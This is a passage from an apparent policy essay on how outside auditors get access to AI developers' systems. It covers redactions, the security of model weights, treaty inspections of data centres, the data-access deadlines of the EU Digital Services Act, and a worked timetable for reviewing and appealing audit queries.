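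The developer pays for the audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the results. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal reasons. It must describe and justify what it removes, as far as those concerns allow. The copy it sends to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General is also redacted, so officials may be unable to tell whether the developer removed something to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment. METR can dispute redactions publicly, but the audit provisions don't give the auditor a right to do so.

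Beers and Toner cite the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill that three senators announced in December 2021, as an example of the legislation they recommend. It would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted, so a public body would take over the veto on the research question. A company that disliked an approved project could still obstruct it by finding fault with the code or withholding the result, so a law that follows this model for AI should also specify who settles disputes over the code and the release of results.

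### How compulsion can endanger a model

Bucknall and colleagues' warning about badly drafted rules applies most clearly to copies of a model's weights. Suppose a law entitled ten evaluators to a copy each, and every copy had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% a year.

Evaluators who work on the developer's machines, or send their code into an enclave there, create no copies of the weights outside the developer's control. The EU regulation provides for access to weights but doesn't say where evaluators must work with them, so the terms of each request will matter a great deal. The Commission must consider experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and a developer can reasonably ask that those arrangements be as strict as its own.

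Switching off logging would keep a provider from seeing what the Commission is testing, but it would also remove the records that would reveal a thief who had taken over the Commission's account. Because outside access carries risks, NTIA concludes that someone needs to vet and monitor researchers. To keep the tests confidential while still allowing monitoring, the system could encrypt the logs with a key that only a third party holds, and the third party would open them only when there were signs of a breach. Limiting outgoing data would also protect the weights without anyone reading the evaluators' queries.

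### Inspections between states

If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, each would want to check the others' data centres. Inspectors might ask to run software there to confirm that the chips were doing only what their owner had declared. The host could suspect the software of copying weights or mapping its network, and the inspectors could suspect the host of faking the results. The two sides would also struggle to find an arbiter that neither regarded as a rival's ally.

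The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar fear about inspectors' equipment. Its Verification Annex lets the host examine the instruments at the point of entry and turn away any that don't match the description of approved equipment. A member state can also request a *challenge inspection* of another it suspects of cheating. The host can then use *managed access*, which allows it to cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. The host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it doesn't give inspectors full access to is unrelated to the suspected breach.

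States could adapt these rules to software by agreeing on a set of inspection programs in advance, after each state had studied the source code. When the inspectors arrived, the host would compare the hash of each program with the agreed one, and could refuse a program only if the hashes differed. Where possible, the programs would output only yes or no. Company audits could borrow the last part of managed access and require a developer that refuses a query to show in some other way that it isn't hiding a fault.

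The comparison fails in several ways. A chemical detector can do very little except detect chemicals, whereas a program can do anything that the computer permits. If its author hid a harmful function in it before the states approved it, the hash would still match every time. Inspectors can also carry a detector and watch it work, but their software would run on a machine that the host controls. Chemicals also tend to leave traces, but *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that a model is essentially a collection of numbers, which its owner can easily copy or move across a border. A host that had studied the approved programs could remove whatever they were designed to detect before the inspectors arrived.

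A secure enclave is meant to prevent a host from faking a program's answers, but Gloria Z explains why existing enclaves might not be good enough for a treaty. Their designers worried mainly about attacks through software. A state that owns the data centre can also attack the chips physically, for example by tapping the connection between processor and memory. In principle, anyone who can certify a chip's signing key can also forge an attestation without the chip. A government might pressure manufacturers in its own country, so relying only on companies from one state would probably be unacceptable. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across several parties' keys. Some products already contain chips with openly published designs, though outsiders still can't see much of how factories make them.

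Even a sound attestation covers only the enclave that produced it. The host could start a second one on the same machine and not declare it. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its owner secretly diverts 1% of them. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The hidden chips would reach it in

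10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days.

The inspectors could check the declarations by rerunning a random sample of the declared tasks. If 1% of the declarations were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the sample can't include tasks that the host never declared. To find those, the inspectors would have to compare the declarations with the building's electricity use and network traffic, which they would measure with meters instead of code.

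## Deadlines, permitted grounds and appeals

If a developer never replies to a query, there is no refusal for an arbiter to overrule. *Time-limited review* therefore gives the developer a fixed number of days to inspect the query and specifies what happens if it misses the deadline. The agreement can also list the grounds on which the developer may object, and let the auditor appeal if she thinks none of them applies.

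Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets out a procedure of this kind. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers access to internal data for studying *systemic risks*, such as harm to elections or to users' health.

The law now applies to an AI developer, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that ChatGPT's search function will come under the Act's duties, including data access. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. A university researcher could then apply, without an invitation from OpenAI, for data on how the search function answers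 questions about insulin.

### Two grounds for objecting

Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, a national authority with duties under the Act. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a *reasoned request*, which specifies the data, the form of access and the date by which the platform must provide it.

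The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change. According to the text of Article 40 in Prighter's *Data access and scrutiny*, a compliance firm's copy of the law, it can do so on only two grounds:

- it does not have access to the data;
- giving access will lead to "significant vulnerabilities" in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets.

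The platform must also propose at least one other way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator has 15 days to decide. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's coordinator, gives the same two grounds in *Article 40 DSA*, its guide for applicants.

The permitted grounds don't include embarrassment, the risk of a lawsuit, the cost of the work or users' privacy. Privacy is left out because the coordinator deals with it before the platform receives the request. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. The coordinator checks that the researchers have a legal basis for using personal data and have assessed the risks, and can also require them to work in a secure environment. A platform therefore can't block a request by writing only "privacy", as the developer did in the refusal log for the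 insulin audit.

"Confidential information" is a much broader term that a platform could apply to almost any internal record. The regulation narrows it by requiring the coordinator to consider whether the platform has substantiated the vulnerability, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the planned form of access already reduces the risk. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, but they may justify a change in the means of access, such as stricter security. An arbiter could apply the same tests to audit code. If a developer objected that an average score might reveal its model's architecture, the arbiter would ask how likely that was, given that the query rounds the average to two decimal places.

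The regulation also allows the coordinator to ask the platform or the researcher for more information, but this does not extend the coordinator's 15-day deadline. If the answers are late or incomplete, the coordinator decides based on the information it has.

For data that is already public, researchers apply directly to the platform, which must give access "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes a tracker on which researchers share their correspondence with platforms. None of the tracked applicants to X got direct access. X either rejected them or sent what looked like pre-written questions, and in several cases each answer led to more questions. The Commission fined X €120 million, partly for making public data unduly difficult to obtain. In July 2026, it accepted X's promise to process applications much faster and avoid unnecessary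 exchanges.

An entry on the research blog snurb.info reports that, under the same law, X rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three quarters. The two companies may have received applications of different quality, and some of the tracking relies on researchers' own reports. Even so, the difference suggests that a researcher's chances depend heavily on which company decides.

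### Mediation, experts and the total time

A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's decision has five working days to request mediation. The two sides then have 20 working days to agree on a mediator and begin, and the mediation may last at most 40 more. The platform pays for all of it. The coordinator may decline to take part, and either side may end the talks. The outcome does not bind the coordinator, whose decision stands if the talks fail.

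The platform can also go to court at any stage. The law firm Matheson notes that a platform that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to appeal under Ireland's Broadcasting Act, which has tight time limits for appeals.

Coordinators can consult independent experts before they issue a request or decide on a change. The experts must declare that they have no ties to the platform or the researchers and no interest in the outcome. They must work without undue delay, but the regulation sets no deadline in days.

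To see how long all this could take, start with the 80 working days that a coordinator has to handle an application. Mediation can add 5 + 20 + 40 = 65. Together that is 145 working days, or 29 weeks. The platform's 15 days to object and the coordinator's 15 days to decide are ordinary days, so the total is

29 × 7 + 15 + 15 = 233 days,

or nearly eight months, before public holidays and court cases. A coordinator that suspects a platform of stalling can decline mediation and save up to 12 weeks. But the coordinator can also extend its own 80 days. It has to give the researcher its reasons and a new date, and the regulation sets no upper limit.

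Only the platform can request mediation. The coordinator must tell the researcher about it and may invite her to join. An audit agreement should let the auditor appeal as well as the developer, since a developer that has refused a query has nothing to appeal.

### How the first applications fared

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don’t succeed* that their team applied for TikTok data on paid political content on 28 October 2025, the day the EU opened its application portal. They applied through the Dutch coordinator, whose assessment was only advisory. The Irish coordinator rejected the application 114 days later, on 19 February 2026, because it failed five of the seven conditions.

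Some of the faults were simple. The researchers worked full-time at universities but failed to prove it, because the Irish coordinator assesses only documents in English or Irish (Coimisiún na Meán, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*) and theirs were in another language. On matters that involved more judgement, the coordinator found that they had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods they wanted, or shown that they could keep the data secure. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and say they applied before most of the official guidance had come out. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

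Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The notice describes them as under assessment and does not give the number approved or rejected. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a 16 September keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. According to these notes, coordinators question applicants over several rounds and had not yet approved any application for non-public data. If this second-hand account is right, the procedure had produced no data in almost 11 months.

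It would also mean that no platform had yet received a request to object to. The two grounds, the 15-day deadlines and the mediation rules are carefully drafted, but there is no evidence yet of how well they restrain a reluctant company. The early evidence is about the coordinators. Giving them the decision removed the platforms' conflict of interest, but coordinators have their own reasons for caution. A coordinator that approves a careless application may have to answer for a leak, while few people will notice if a study never takes place.

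### Adapting the rules to audit code

The Act regulates access to data. Once researchers have access, they run their own analyses without needing approval for each piece of code. The European Commission's regulation forbids platforms from restricting standard analytical tools in ways that may hinder the research, unless the coordinator's request explicitly allows it. The American research data centres similarly approve a project once and then let the researcher work.

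Its time limits would be far too long for individual queries. If a developer used 15 days to object to each of 40 successive queries and an arbiter used 15 days to decide, the audit would take 40 × 30 = 1,200 days, more than three years. But the structure still works with shorter periods:

| Under the Digital Services Act | For a query |
|---|---|
| The platform has 15 days to object | The developer has two working days |
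| It must rely on one of two grounds | It must rely on a listed ground and identify the line of code or part of the result at fault |
| It must propose an alternative | It must propose a version that it would approve |
| The coordinator decides within 15 days | An arbiter decides within three working days |
| Questions do not extend the coordinator's deadline | Questions do not extend either deadline |

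The list of permitted grounds must be longer for a query. No coordinator has checked the auditor's plans for personal data, so the developer must be able to object that a result would identify someone. The list should also include the other justified objections from code review, such as that a query is outside the agreed scope, because an arbiter can check each of them.

Requiring the developer to offer an alternative discourages vague refusals and also saves time. The developer has already said it would approve the alternative, so the auditor can run it the same day if it answers her question. If she has to guess what the developer would accept, each guess takes another two days.

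The Act is a poor model for keeping an auditor's suspicions secret. When the coordinator sends a request to a platform, it also publishes a summary with the research topic and the data requested. If the researchers use a secure environment, its operator, which may be the platform itself, must keep logs that allow an audit of all the processing there. An audit agreement should keep the topic confidential until the report comes out and require the queries to run where the developer can't read them.

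### When the developer misses the deadline

If a platform doesn't object within its 15 days, the coordinator's request stands and the platform must provide the data by the stated date. This is formally approval by default, but the platform still has to hand over the data, and the Commission has to enforce the law if it doesn't. In a secure enclave, the parties could automate a deadline by loading a rule that runs the query after two working days unless the developer has objected, as long as the enclave takes the time from a source that the host can't alter.

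Approval is only one of three possible consequences:

| If the developer doesn't answer | Effect on security | Effect on the incentive to stall |
|---|---|---|
| The query runs | A harmful query may run without anyone reading it | Stalling costs the developer its veto |
| The query counts as refused | Nothing runs unread | Stalling works as well as a refusal, and requires no reason |
| The query goes to an arbiter | Someone still reads the code | Stalling gains a few days but costs the developer its say |

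Approval by default is dangerous if the auditor can choose when to submit queries and how many. Suppose she submits 40 at once and the developer has one reviewer, who takes 28 minutes over each, the pace of the 2024 enclave pilot. In two working days, or 16 hours, the reviewer gets through 34 of them, and the other six run unread. A dishonest auditor could put her harmful query at the end of the batch, or submit it when she knew the reviewer was away. The agreement should limit how many queries can be under review at once.

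Automatic checks reduce the danger further, but a query that passes them could still return a small design secret, such as the number of layers in the model. So a developer with valuable design secrets has good reason to oppose default approval, even for queries that pass.

Refusal by default, where a missed deadline counts as a refusal, is better for an auditor than having no deadline. She gets a dated refusal that she can appeal and include in her count, instead of a request that stays pending until the audit ends. She should also be able to report separately how many refusals were silent, because a developer that misses 12 of 40 deadlines gives readers no reasons to judge for those 12 refusals.

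Referral to an arbiter is usually the best choice, because it preserves the security check without leaving it to the developer. It has two weaknesses. A developer could save its own staff time by ignoring every query and letting the arbiter do the work, so it should pay the full fee for any query that reaches the arbiter through its silence. And the arbiter may also be late, so the agreement needs a final step that happens without anyone's decision. A clause might read:

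The developer answers each query within two working days. If it objects, it names the permitted ground and the line of code or part of the result at fault, and proposes a version it would approve. If it does not answer, the query goes to the arbiter. The auditor may also send the arbiter any query the developer refuses. The arbiter decides within three working days. If the arbiter does not decide in time, the query runs if it has passed every automatic check. Otherwise, it does not run, and the auditor reports it as unanswered.

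A developer with valuable design secrets to protect could ask for a second arbiter in place of the automatic run. It could also reasonably ask for a few extensions, since a reviewer may fall ill or find something alarming that takes longer to understand. Three two-day extensions would add at most six working days to the audit.

### The 24-day clock in the Iran nuclear agreement

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, used referral to settle disputes over inspections. If the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to visit a site that Iran had not declared, Iran and the agency had 14 days from the request to agree on access or on another way to resolve the agency's concerns. If they failed, a commission of the agreement's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran should do. Iran then had three days to do it, so the whole process could take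 up to 24 days.

The commission could decide by five votes out of eight. Its members were Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, so Iran, China and Russia together could not have blocked a decision. An audit panel that included the developer could copy this rule and let the developer argue its case without giving it a veto.

The deadline ran only from the agency's formal request for access. Before making the request, the agency had to explain its concerns and give Iran a chance to answer them, and this stage had no time limit. A developer could similarly delay the start of an audit deadline if it can insist on informal discussions before accepting a query for review. The two working days should therefore start when the auditor submits the code.

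Any waiting period also gives the inspected side time to hide evidence. Nuclear material tends to leave traces that inspectors can find weeks later, but a developer can delete log entries in minutes, so even a short deadline doesn't remove the need to fingerprint the log before the first query.

### A timetable for 40 queries

Suppose the insulin auditor has 40 queries and the developer has agreed to approve some kinds of query in advance. The two sides write a *template*, a query with blanks for the auditor to fill in. The partly redacted insulin query could be the template, with its hidden function as the blank. Both sides approve the visible part once. After that, software checks that each new query has the same visible code, that its hidden part calls only functions on the allowlist, and that it fits within the privacy budget. A query that passes these checks runs the same day.

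France's committee on statistical secrecy handles nearly 750 requests a year for access to government data. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that the committee is studying broader authorisations combined with continuous checks on how researchers use the data.

Thirty of the 40 queries match the template. The other ten each need a review that takes two working days. The developer refuses two of these with written reasons, and the auditor appeals the same day. The arbiter takes three working days to decide each appeal.

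If none of the queries depends on another, the auditor submits all 40 on the first day. The 30 template queries run at once, the developer answers the other ten by the end of day two, and the arbiter decides both appeals by the end of day five. If each query depends on the answer to the one before, the waiting times add up:

30 × 0 + 10 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 26 working days.

Most audits fall somewhere in between. Suppose the auditor follows five separate lines of inquiry, each with six template queries and two that need review. The lines run in parallel, so the audit takes as long as the slowest one.

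| Working days spent on | All in parallel | Five lines of eight | Each depends on the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 template queries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten reviews | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Two appeals | 3 | 3, or 6 if both fall in one line | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 7 or 10 | 26 |

These totals leave out the auditor's own work. If she needs half a day to study each result and write the next query, 40 successive queries add 20 working days, for a total of 46, which is still within the 60 working days of the earlier example. Without the template, all 40 queries would need review, and the same audit would take 40 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 20 = 106 working days.

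The template therefore saves 60 working days, and the parties should negotiate it carefully. When queries depend on one another, each one outside the template adds two days. A developer that wanted to slow the audit could insist on a template so narrow that few queries matched it. The auditor can test a proposed template before she signs by drafting 10 or 20 queries she expects to need and counting how many fit.

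The developer also has reason to be careful with the template, because a flaw in it affects every query that uses it. The privacy budget limits what an auditor could learn about one user by comparing results, but dividing it among 40 queries leaves little for each. If the queries all count the same people and split a total budget of ε = 1 equally, each gets ε = 0.025, and each count is off by about 40 on average. The parties may need to choose between fewer queries and less accurate answers.

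A developer can still cause some delay. If it refuses all ten of the queries that need review, and the auditor appeals every time, the successive audit takes 10 × 2 + 10 × 3 = 50 working days instead of 26, not counting the auditor's own work. Making the loser pay for each appeal would hardly discourage the developer, because an appeal would cost only about $233 at the arbiter's rate and pace in the earlier example.

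Losing control of reviews deters a developer more than paying the fee. The agreement could provide that once the arbiter has overturned three of the developer's refusals, all later queries that need review go straight to the arbiter. The auditor should face a similar rule. If she loses three appeals in a row, she could have to pay for the next ones herself, since repeated losses are evidence that her code needs more work.
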